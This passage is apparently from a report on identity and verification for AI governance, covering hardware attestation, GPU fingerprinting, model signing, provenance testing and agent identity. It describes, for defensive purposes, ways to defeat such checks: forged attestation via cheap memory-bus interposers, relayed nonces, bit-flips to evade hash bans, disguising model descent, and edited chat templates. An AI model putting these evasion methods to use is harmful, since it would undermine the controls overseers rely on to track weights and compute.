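Face recognition is still acceptable, but only if the system can detect a presentation attack, such as a photograph or mask held up to the camera. NIST also wants organisations to look for injection attacks, in which someone feeds false data into the system as if it came from the real sensor.

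The error rates allowed in a standard show how much harder deliberate imitation is to stop. A biometric system may wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 strangers who make no attempt to imitate the user. When impostors do try, the recommended target in testing is to accept fewer than 7%, up to 700 times that rate. These thresholds don't measure how often AI imitations succeed in practice, but they suggest that face recognition alone would be a poor way to protect a model release.

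NIST accepts a face, like a fingerprint, only in combination with a physical device. It prefers that the device make the comparison, because comparing faces on a central server invites attacks on a larger scale. Even a flawless video of Ines is therefore of little use to someone without her phone or security key. Carlson was right to expect biometric checks to come under pressure, but a login can remain secure even if they fail.

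Her forecast is more worrying for conversations, which no login standard governs. A support agent who recognises Ines's voice on the telephone is doing roughly what NIST prohibits software from doing, and nobody has tested how often the agent is wrong. An impostor could also target Ines herself by imitating her manager on a video call and telling her to approve a release tonight. She may then log in with her own key and approve it. Her login would be genuine, even though the instruction came from an impostor.

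Harrow could give no weight to a familiar voice or face. The manager would have to log in with a hardware key and enter the request in the release system, where Ines could check it. Requiring two people to approve each release would also help, provided the same video call can't persuade both.

### Approvals nobody reads

Ines can pass every identity check and still not know what she is approving. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns about this problem with AI agents. Companies often control an agent by having a person approve its requests for new data or tools. If the requests come too often, people start to "reflexively click 'allow'" to keep work going. Fisher and Galluzzo call this consent fatigue and compare it to the effect of the repeated login prompts that attackers use.

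Consent fatigue may be the harder of the two to prevent, because nearly all of an agent's requests may be legitimate, whereas a stream of login prompts that Ines didn't start is a sign of an attack. If an agent preparing version 2.2 asks her for permission 200 times a day and one request is harmful, clicking "allow" without reading is the right answer 199 times, and each time strengthens the habit. A passkey doesn't help, because Ines is the person clicking. If she had to touch a security key for each request, she might just start doing that without reading too.

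Fisher and Galluzzo give no figures on how often people approve agents' requests without reading them, so their warning is based on the comparison with login prompts and on comments that NIST collected from the field. The comparison is persuasive because in both cases users have an incentive to approve the request to end the interruption.

They suggest "flight plans" as one possible remedy. The agent sets out its intended actions in advance, and the person approves the plan as a whole. Ines might then read one page properly instead of skimming 200 requests. A reader commenting on the post points out that after any approval given at the start, an agent may switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to the same goal. Requiring new approval for every change would bring back the stream of requests. Harrow could let the agent carry out routine steps within fixed limits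 and require Ines's approval only for the few that are hard to reverse, above all signing the release.

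## Giving a chip an identity that is hard to copy

Even when Ines's approval is genuine, someone could run the approved model on the wrong hardware. The argument's second premise is that each component has an identity that no other component can use. A chip's traditional identity is its serial number. Suppose Harrow releases the decryption key for version 2.1 only to servers with an approved GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models). The hospital's GPU has the number 4417 printed on its case, but anyone who has seen that label can print a copy.

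A number stored inside the chip isn't much safer. Harrow can't see the chip, so it has to get the number from software on the server. Whoever controls the server can make that software return 4417 no matter which chip is installed.

Serial numbers are still useful for bookkeeping. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates a registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to destruction as achievable in the near term. Fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023, so a registry could start with a short list of sources. But an inspector or remote server looking up a serial number still needs proof that the chip being checked is the one in the registry.

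### A private key for each chip

The maker can provide that proof by giving every chip its own private key and signing a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia fuses keys onto its H100, a data-centre GPU, during manufacture, according to Ansari, who cites a report by the research organisation RAND. Harrow can then check GPU 4417 the way a website checks a passkey, by sending it a random challenge to sign.

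As with a hardware-bound passkey, the private key must never leave the chip, because the signature identifies the chip only as long as nobody has a second copy of the key.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses the same key to report which software the chip has loaded. When Harrow decides whether to send the hospital's server the decryption key for version 2.1, the exchange runs as follows:

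1. Harrow's verifier sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip retrieves its measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and other software it loaded when it started.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together and returns them as a report.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate chain up to the maker's root, and makes sure that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
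5. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of known good values.
6. If everything matches, Harrow releases the decryption key.

Without the nonce, an attacker could install malicious firmware and replay a report from before the change. The chip must sign the nonce and the measurements as one message. Otherwise, an attacker could attach old measurements to a new nonce.

The measurements are trustworthy only if the chip takes them in the right order. Each stage of the startup process hashes the next stage before handing over control, so malicious software is measured before it can run and falsify its own measurement. Nothing measures the first stage, so makers usually put it in permanent memory and treat it as part of the root of trust.

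Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that the maker hasn't signed. Harrow still needs the list of known good values, because outdated firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature.

A measurement describes software at the moment it loads. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program, the hash stays the same, so the next report does not reveal the attack.

### What an Nvidia report covers

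An ordinary processor, the CPU, controls the GPU, so a report about the GPU alone leaves out much of the machine. Intel states in its documentation that a GPU alone isn't a complete trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. The GPU relies on a TEE in the CPU, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The CPU's TEE holds a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, and keeps that machine's memory encrypted.

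Harrow therefore needs two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how they work together on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's chips. The CPU's report contains measurements of the virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers the GPU, which starts in a confidential mode. The GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after the chain of attestations has been verified. Encryption then protects the link between the CPU and the GPU, as well as the links between GPUs in the same system.

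The protection between GPUs is an important addition. As late as April 2026, Ansari described the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the central limitation of Nvidia's system, since the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of them. Even with this protection, anyone checking a whole training run would have to collect reports from every machine involved and establish that none was missing.

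Neither report gives the chip's location or owner. Checking location also requires measuring how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The reports may not identify the model either. If the virtual machine loads the weights after it starts, its startup measurements don't include them, so the measured software would have to verify Harrow's manifest itself. Checking in detail what a customer is computing is harder still. Ansari cites a judgement by Heim and colleagues that this is currently impossible without looking at the customer's code or data.

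Outsiders also know little about how the GPU side works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered and incomplete information. Only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source, and the paper offers reasoned speculation about some of the parts it couldn't test. Harrow would be trusting Nvidia to certify the right chips and to have built them as described.

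### A genuine chip that answers for another machine

Suppose the hospital rents its server from a hosting company that wants to steal the weights. The company has one properly configured server and one that it has modified to copy everything it receives. When Harrow's nonce reaches the modified server, that server passes it to the properly configured one, whose GPU signs it. The signature, certificate, nonce and measurements are all genuine, so Harrow sends the decryption key to the modified server.

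A nonce proves only that the reply is recent. To stop the relay, the honest server has to tie its report to the connection on which Harrow will send its secrets. It can do this by generating a key pair inside its protected area and including the public key in the signed report. If Harrow encrypts its reply with that public key, the modified server can pass the reply along but can't read it. Channel binding protects logins in a similar way.

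Engineers are still arguing about how best to do this. The IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a September draft, examines proposals to attest a machine while an encrypted connection is being set up. It lists the binding mechanism among the key factors for judging them.

On Nvidia's system, the binding depends on the CPU. The virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU, so a trustworthy virtual machine can check that the GPU in the report is the one it is using. Harrow relies on the CPU's report to establish that the virtual machine is trustworthy. If the hosting company can forge that report, it can pair the forgery with a genuine report from somebody else's GPU.

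### Forged reports for under a thousand dollars

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They had physical access to the machine and could modify its operating system, as a hosting company can. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

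The underlying weakness is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who can't read the data can still recognise when it repeats. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

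The researchers extracted the key used to authenticate an Intel server's attestations, even though the server was fully up to date and Intel's own service rated it as trusted. They could then sign reports for software running without any protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's check. They don't describe extracting a key from the GPU. They didn't need one because the GPU's report was genuine, and they used the forged CPU report to hide that it came from another machine.

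The team showed that the attack would also let a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, steal configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, which have an extra defence against such attacks.

A related attack, WireTap, had come out four weeks earlier and targeted an older type of memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that it also needed less than $1,000 of hardware, and that the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep computation confidential, and the network sent them a master secret. The WireTap researchers recommended that such networks stop accepting unknown machines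 based on attestation alone.

The makers haven't disputed these results. In its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledges that the attack succeeded and says it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are "out of scope". SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor already in use, can't change how the memory encryption works. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), cite an August 2025 white paper in which Nvidia staff say that the company's confidential computing isn't designed to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access either.

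The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever runs the building. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider mainly wants protection from other tenants and malicious software, and a physical attacker would have to get past the guards. But some companies that rely on the technology describe it more generously than its makers do. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that an enclave, another name for a TEE, "includes protections against physical attacks", and notes that Microsoft discusses TEEs at length in its marketing without mentioning the exclusion.

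The exclusion is much more serious for controlling AI, because the person the check is meant to constrain often owns the machine. Harrow wants to know that a customer can't copy its weights. A government might want to know that a company is using its chips as it promised. In both cases, the potential cheat can keep the server in a locked room and spend as long as they want tampering with it. Ansari accepts that hardware can't be made completely tamper-proof and suggests aiming to ensure that inspectors can detect tampering, as in nuclear verification.

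Chuang and colleagues mention that some blockchain projects have begun to adopt a partial remedy, an allow-list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Harrow could likewise accept reports only from listed machines at hosting companies it trusts. It would then depend on those companies' physical security and staff, and on nobody having attacked a processor before delivery.

### When a key leaks

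If an attacker extracts the key of GPU 4417, they can impersonate that one chip until Nvidia revokes its certificate. Since the forged reports pass every check, the first clue may be the same chip appearing to work in two places.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access to copy a chip's identity. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, using software alone. The chip derives its attestation key from this seed and its firmware version, so that a chip with old, flawed firmware can't sign as an updated one. Someone with the seed can compute the key for any version and forge a report that a machine has a security update it never received.

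A leak of the maker's own certificate-signing key would be far worse. An attacker could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to GPU 9999 even if no such chip exists, and sign whatever measurements Harrow expects to see. Revoking that certificate wouldn't help for long, because the attacker could invent another chip in seconds. The maker would have to withdraw the leaked key, and every genuine chip whose certificate depended on it would fail attestation too.

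The genuine chips would still have their own private keys. If the maker had kept a reliable list of the matching public keys from before the leak, it could certify the chips again under a new key without replacing any hardware. Harrow could also protect itself with an allow-list of individual chips, provided the list holds their public keys. A list of serial numbers would fail, because the attacker could issue a second certificate for number 4417.

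If the leaked key is the one that signs firmware, recovery may be impossible for chips already sold. Secure boot uses the matching public key to check firmware, and the maker can't change that key if it is built into permanent circuitry. The attacker's firmware would then load on every such chip. Attestation might still expose the firmware, as long as the part of the chip that takes the measurements loads first and the attacker can't replace that part.

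### Fingerprints from manufacturing

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by physical differences that arise by accident during manufacturing. No two chips of the same model are exactly alike, and some of the differences affect timing in ways that software can measure. An attacker with a microscope couldn't read out this fingerprint as they could a key, because it isn't a number stored in one place. Engineers call a physical feature used this way a physically unclonable function, though "unclonable" is a design goal that researchers have to test for each kind of chip.

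Their method makes the GPU's many small processors race to add one to a shared counter. Each processor records the number it found, which reflects the order of arrival, and over many rounds these records form a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets random delays and determines which thread of each processor takes part, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a trusted server would send one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one. It would use each seed only once, because the chip's owner could save the fingerprint and replay it.

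Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs that they rented through a cloud service. They ran each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. To compare fingerprints f and g, they added up the differences between corresponding entries,

d(f, g) = Σ |fᵢ − gᵢ|,

so a small distance suggests the same chip. They used eight of the ten runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of two runs, it did so every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

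These are impressive results for a method that needs no special equipment, but picking the right chip out of 24 is easier than authenticating one, because an unregistered chip also has a closest match in the database. A working system would have to reject chips whose fingerprints are too far from their closest match, and the accuracy figures don't show how often it would still accept an impostor. Setting that cutoff could be difficult, since fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot. Even if a check misidentified only 1.5% of genuine chips, the upper end of what the paired result allows, a single round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would raise 1,500 false alarms.

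Nobody has yet shown that these fingerprints survive years of use, transport or changes in temperature. Tee and Happel list this as future work. They say the scheme is secure only if an attacker can't simulate a chip accurately and quickly enough to answer without the chip. As a safeguard, they suggest developing many fingerprinting methods, some of which attackers won't have seen. The maker would have to run those methods on each chip before selling it, so that there are earlier answers to compare later ones with.

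Registration looks practical. A weekly check for five years would use about 260 seeds, and running each seed eight times would occupy a new chip for around an hour and 40 minutes. Unlike a list of public keys, the resulting fingerprint database would need strong protection against copying, because a thief with a copy could answer every future challenge.

Other studies offer some support. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared how long different parts of two L40 GPUs took to reach shared memory. The chips' average times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the chips differed enough that a classifier always told them apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that the timing patterns of two Blackwell GPUs barely changed under heavy load, which addresses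 part of the concern about stability. But the first study had only two chips of the same model, and the second compared two different products.

Some fingerprints identify only the model of a chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic to detect when someone has moved a computation to another model of GPU, but its method can't tell apart two GPUs of the same model. The group Unemployment Labs looked for traces of hardware in published AI model weights. Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*, reports that the group's method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that it matched six Chinese models to Blackwell GPUs. Such traces point to the type of chip that generated a model's initial weights, not to an individual chip, and a different type may have done the rest of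 the training.

Even a perfect fingerprint would contain no information about the chip's firmware, and a genuine chip can still compute a fingerprint on behalf of another machine. Attestation covers these gaps. Fingerprints would therefore work best alongside keys, so that an attacker who had extracted a chip's key would still have to reproduce the chip's timing.

### A chip switched off in a warehouse

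Keys and fingerprints both require the chip to respond to a challenge. A GPU in a box can't respond, and a remote verifier can't tell whether an unresponsive chip is a spare, has broken down or is running in another country on a network that blocks the challenges. Treating every unresponsive chip as stolen would punish companies that keep spares, but ignoring unresponsive chips would let smugglers evade the check easily. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

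CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared remote checks with physical inspections as ways of locating AI chips. It found remote checks more cost-effective, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

The printed serial number helps an inspector find the right box quickly. But an owner who has sold GPU 4417 could put the same number on a broken or cheaper chip, so the inspector shouldn't rely on the label alone. Plugging the GPU into a trusted test machine and sending it a fresh challenge would show whether it is the original, and the inspector could do this for a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 stored GPUs were fakes, testing 60 GPUs chosen at random would expose at least one fake about 96% of the time.

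## Giving software and model weights an identity

A file is easier to identify than a chip. Its hash is computed from its contents, so altered weights can't pass as Harrow 2.1, which is what premise 2 requires. But a file can stop matching Harrow 2.1's hash and still be, for most practical purposes, the same model.

### Signing forty files at once

Maruseac and colleagues describe a format that keeps the manifest of file hashes and its single signature in a separate file, so Harrow can sign a model without repackaging it.

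*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers how to hash models of different sizes. One hash can cover all the files of a small model. For a larger model, the developer hashes each file separately so that several processors can work at once, and for the largest models, the developer hashes portions of each file. Models range from under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). A server that reads one gigabyte a second needs almost 17 minutes to read a terabyte, so checking a model of that size every time it loads would cause long delays.

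The developer can also combine the hashes into a single root hash. In the simplest version,

R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₄₀),

where h₁ to h₄₀ are the file hashes in a fixed order and ‖ means joining them end to end. Changing any file changes its hash and therefore R, so the hospital's allow-list needs only one entry for Harrow 2.1.

An attacker could leave all forty files untouched and add a forty-first, such as a script that the loading software runs automatically. Every hash in the manifest would still match, so the hospital should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list. It can safely skip listed files that it won't use, for instance if Harrow ships the same weights in two formats.

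CoSAI recommends signing model weights as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter them in between. The hospital should check the signature right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory.

### Who signs

NVIDIA started signing the models in its NGC Catalog in March 2025, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major model library to do this. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step, so some customers probably skip it.

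No public count of signed and unsigned models seems to exist. Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Very few of these are likely to have a signature on everything they contain, since *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers rarely sign a whole release on open model libraries.

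Developers commonly sign the weights but not smaller files such as the chat template, which arranges instructions and the user's message into the model's input format. An attacker who edits the template can change the model's input in every conversation without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use would reveal the edit.

### Bills of materials

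An AI bill of materials lists the files shipped with a model and what went into them, whereas Harrow's manifest lists only the files shipped. It is modelled on the software bill of materials, which lists the libraries inside a program. For Harrow 2.1, it might name the training datasets, the training code, any earlier model Harrow started from, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). It would also list adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the main file.

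Prompts and adapters belong on the list because they can change what a model does without changing the hash of its main weights. If a hospital employee rewrites the system prompt to say that letters should never mention side effects, the weights still match the allow-list. Otsuka and colleagues therefore treat a model and a configured agent as having separate identities, so two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently.

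A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find poisoned records in a public dataset, the hospital can search its bills for every model trained on that dataset. CycloneDX ML-BOM is one format for these lists. CoSAI also mentions SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, as a format for a model's manifest. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let developers add training data sources and hardware details to the signed record.

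Few developers publish basic information about where their models came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the public metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. The metadata listed a base model for only 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. Some of the others may have no base model, but practically all of them must have had training data. Hugging Face also doesn't verify what developers enter.

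### One changed weight

Suppose Harrow 2.1 has seven billion 16-bit weights, and someone changes the last bit of one of them. The file's hash changes, so the signature check fails, even though the model would almost certainly write the same discharge letters as before.

Whether a model with one changed bit is still the same component depends on why someone is asking. If the hospital wants to know whether this is the model it tested, it should treat the model as different, because a failed hash check doesn't show how much changed and a clean copy is easy to download. If Harrow suspects a competitor of selling its model under another name, the model is still the same despite the changed bit. A hash can't be used to establish this, because any change makes the check fail.

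### Compressed copies

Most people who run AI models on their own computers use copies in which nearly all the weights differ from the original. These copies have been made small enough through quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a seven-billion-weight model that shrinks from roughly 15 gigabytes to 4.4.

In a common method, the software divides the weights into blocks and picks a scale for each block. It then replaces every weight with a small whole number, so that

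weight ≈ scale × whole number.

With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7, which the computer later reads back as 0.14. The software searches for the scale that loses the least information. It often also uses calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text.

The developer usually signs only the original weights, and someone else compresses them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file, which would show that nobody had added anything. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded enough about the compression to meet their standard.

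The missing details matter because two honest people can get different files from the same weights and settings. Liu and Tsai compressed one model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor. The results differed in three of the four formats tested. One machine multiplied and added in a single step and rounded once, while the other rounded after each operation. When two possible scales for a block of weights were nearly tied, the difference in rounding could change which one the software chose, and therefore the numbers stored for that block. Turning off the combined operation made the results match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

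None of the 198 files could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for most of the missing details. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Once they supplied two settings missing from the documentation, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on the Linux machine. This suggests the problem is fixable, although all four repositories came from one publisher. However, when they recomputed the calibration data from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, so anyone who compresses a model also needs to publish the calibration file.

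The hospital should get a compressed copy signed by Harrow, or make its own, test it and put that file's hash on its allow-list. A signature from whoever compressed the model isn't enough, because someone who had added a backdoor could sign the file just as easily.

A system that checks model weights shouldn't accept a copy just because it is very close to the original. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate tampering from harmless rounding differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, random changes to as many as 0.2% of them, or three million, could go undetected. The statistics also did not detect a deliberate edit to one part of the model.

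### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. If the hospital fine-tunes Harrow 2.1 on ten thousand of its own letters, the new model may write in the hospital's style but may also repeat a careless doctor's bad habit. The hospital's tests of 2.1 don't cover the new model, so it needs its own tests and its own entry on the allow-list. CoSAI says that whoever alters a model should sign the result as a new model. The signature can also record which signed model the new one was made from.

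Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, which leaves a trace of the parent. One way to detect it is to treat the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, a and b, and compute the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The measure also works on compressed copies. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a freely available model, scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Heavy fine-tuning can lower the score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops for some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, though the newer measure it proposes stayed close to 1.

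A merged model has more than one parent. In the simplest kind of merge, someone averages the corresponding weights of two models:

w = αa + (1 − α)b.

If α is 0.5, the merged model is as much Harrow's as the other developer's. Bin Adil and Aamir show that one can often work out the recipe afterwards. The parents usually descend from a common ancestor and have almost identical weights, so the method first subtracts the ancestor's weights from theirs and the merged model's. This leaves what each parent learned separately, and ordinary regression can then estimate how much of each went into the merge. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

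The recipe for a merge doesn't determine whether the result counts as a version of Harrow's model. It plausibly does if Harrow's model has 90% of the weight and plausibly doesn't at 5%, but there is no natural cutoff in between, so a licence or law would have to set one.

A distilled model has none of the original's weights. To make one from Harrow 2.1, a developer trains another model, possibly of a different size and design, to imitate Harrow 2.1's answers to many questions. The result is a different component as a file. But if someone banned Harrow 2.1 because it gave good instructions for making a pathogen, a distilled model that gives the same instructions is just as dangerous. Comparing weights can't show that one model was distilled from the other, and Bin Adil and Aamir say their method can't detect distillation.

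### Why a list of hashes can't enforce a ban

Suppose a regulator bans a model called Harrow 2.0 for inventing drug doses and sends every hosting company the hash of its weights file. Anyone who wants to keep using the model can change one bit of the file, which gives it a different hash. If the model has seven billion weights, changing the last bit of one weight can produce seven billion different files, and changing it in two weights can produce more than 10¹⁹, too many for the regulator to list. Compressing the model also changes the hash, so people who do this for ordinary reasons will escape the ban too, perhaps without knowing the ban exists.

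The same sensitivity that lets someone get around a ban by changing one bit makes an allow-list strong, because an approved model won't load if a bit has been changed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable states, uses an allow-list so that only code that has passed testing and been signed may run on systems with direct access to protected model weights.

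Revoking Harrow's signature on version 2.0 enforces the ban only on machines that refuse unsigned files, and those machines already use a kind of allow-list.

An allow-list can therefore serve as a ban wherever one organisation controls the machines. The hospital needs only a few models and can test each of them. A country that did the same would have to review millions of models or forbid most of them, and under premise 3, every capable machine would have to enforce the list.

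### Testing for descent

A ban could instead cover every model that descends from Harrow 2.0. Investigators would then need a test for descent, and researchers have developed several that don't require an exact match.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only a model's answers. Their program sends the same random prompts to the suspect and to the possible parent, then records how often both produce the same next token (a word or piece of a word). For T prompts x₁ to x_T, the agreement between models f and g is

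μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There is no fixed value of μ that proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. The program therefore measures the suspect's agreement with a set of unrelated control models. It reports descent only if the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more than every control does.

The test's precision, the share of reported relationships that are real, depends heavily on the choice of controls. Two medical models from different companies may answer alike because they learned from similar textbooks, and general-purpose controls would make that similarity look like descent. On the more varied of the two benchmarks, using only four randomly chosen controls cut precision to under 10%. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 on that benchmark raised the share of true descendants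 found from 56% to 77%, but lowered precision from 95% to 92% because the test began to pick up weaker similarities with other causes.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model was derived from another by checking whether they make the same mistakes. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong confidently and consistently, even when the options are reordered, and that unrelated models seldom get wrong in the same way. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of one model chose the same answer as its parent 39 times, while an unrelated model did so 10 times. On 40 random questions, the scores were closer, at 32 and 21.

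Other tests need the suspect model's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two models had started training from separate random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir combine the cosine score with three other comparisons and need to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model.

| Test | What it needs from the suspect | Tested on | False alarms | Descendants found |
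|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | More than 600 models | 5–10% of reported relationships | 80–90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 770 pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs | 87.8% |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights | 210 pairs | Limit chosen in advance | All related pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 120 pairs | None of 107 unrelated pairs | Right parent named for all 13 |

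The results from weights look better, but the samples are small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The pairs weren't independent, because the same 15 suspects appear repeatedly. The models in the Nikolić study had at most four billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. The 87.8% in the Stemma study combines several kinds of change, including distillation, and the rate for any one kind could be much lower.

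Some published accuracy figures come from tests that are easier than a real investigation because, as with the 24 GPUs, the right answer is always among the choices. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 derived models to the right one of six families, with the narrowest margins for merged models. An investigator also has to recognise a model that belongs to none of the families. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) finds no clear similarity boundary for deciding this, and proposes a test that returns a set of likely ancestors.

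Even a 1% false alarm rate is a serious problem when checking millions of models. If 1,000 of the 2.9 million on Hugging Face descended from Harrow 2.0, a test with Stemma's error rates would find 878 of them and wrongly flag about 29,000 others. Only about 3% of the flagged models would be true descendants, so an automatic ban would mostly penalize innocent developers. Investigators could narrow the list by comparing the weights of the flagged models, or start with a model they already suspect. When Nikolić and colleagues named the possible parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%.

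A high similarity score may not settle whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between a statistical pattern in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir say the number was hard to interpret until people saw that unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also say that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

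These tests are weakest against deliberate disguise. Both tests that use only answers assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade them, but someone dodging a ban has a strong motive to do so. They could train the model to answer differently on unusual prompts. They could also reorder its internal units, which leaves every answer the same but moves the weights to new positions, so a simple comparison of weights shows little similarity. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes a second test that withstands this kind of disguise by matching up the models' internal activity. It does not give the exact probabilities that the first test does, and it needs the weights, which the operator of a private service can refuse to hand over.

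Descent tests are therefore good enough to start an investigation or support a licence dispute, but not to decide automatically what may run. They also can't be used to approve a model, because a poisoned copy of Harrow 2.1 would correctly score as a very close relative of the original.

### Counting copies

If two GPUs both report the identifier 4417, one of them must be an impostor or a relay, but any number of copies of the model Harrow 2.1 can have the same hash and all be genuine. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, so nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running model without tying it to hardware.

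A regulator can therefore know the hash of every approved model without knowing how many copies are running or where. Harrow could count the servers to which it has released a decryption key, but one server can run several copies. If someone extracts the decrypted weights, copies made from them will have the correct hashes but need no key from Harrow, so they will never appear in its count.

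## Giving a running AI agent an identity

The hash of Harrow 2.1 is the same for every running copy, so it can't show which copy sent a discharge letter to the wrong address. Suppose the hospital has built an agent on the model that reads medical records, drafts letters and emails them to family doctors. Premise 2 requires that nothing else can pass as this agent, but the hospital must first decide what "this agent" refers to. An ID could name four different things:

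- the model, Harrow 2.1;
- the running copy, which started at 9.02 on one server with its own instructions and memory;
- the operator, in this case the hospital;
- the person the agent is working for, such as Dr Brandt, who asked for the letter.

After an accident, Harrow will want to know which model was running, to look for a fault. An administrator who wants to stop the agent has to find the running copy, and a patient's lawyer will ask who operated it. The records service needs Dr Brandt's name before anything goes wrong, because she may open only her own patients' files.

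### Eighteen agents or one

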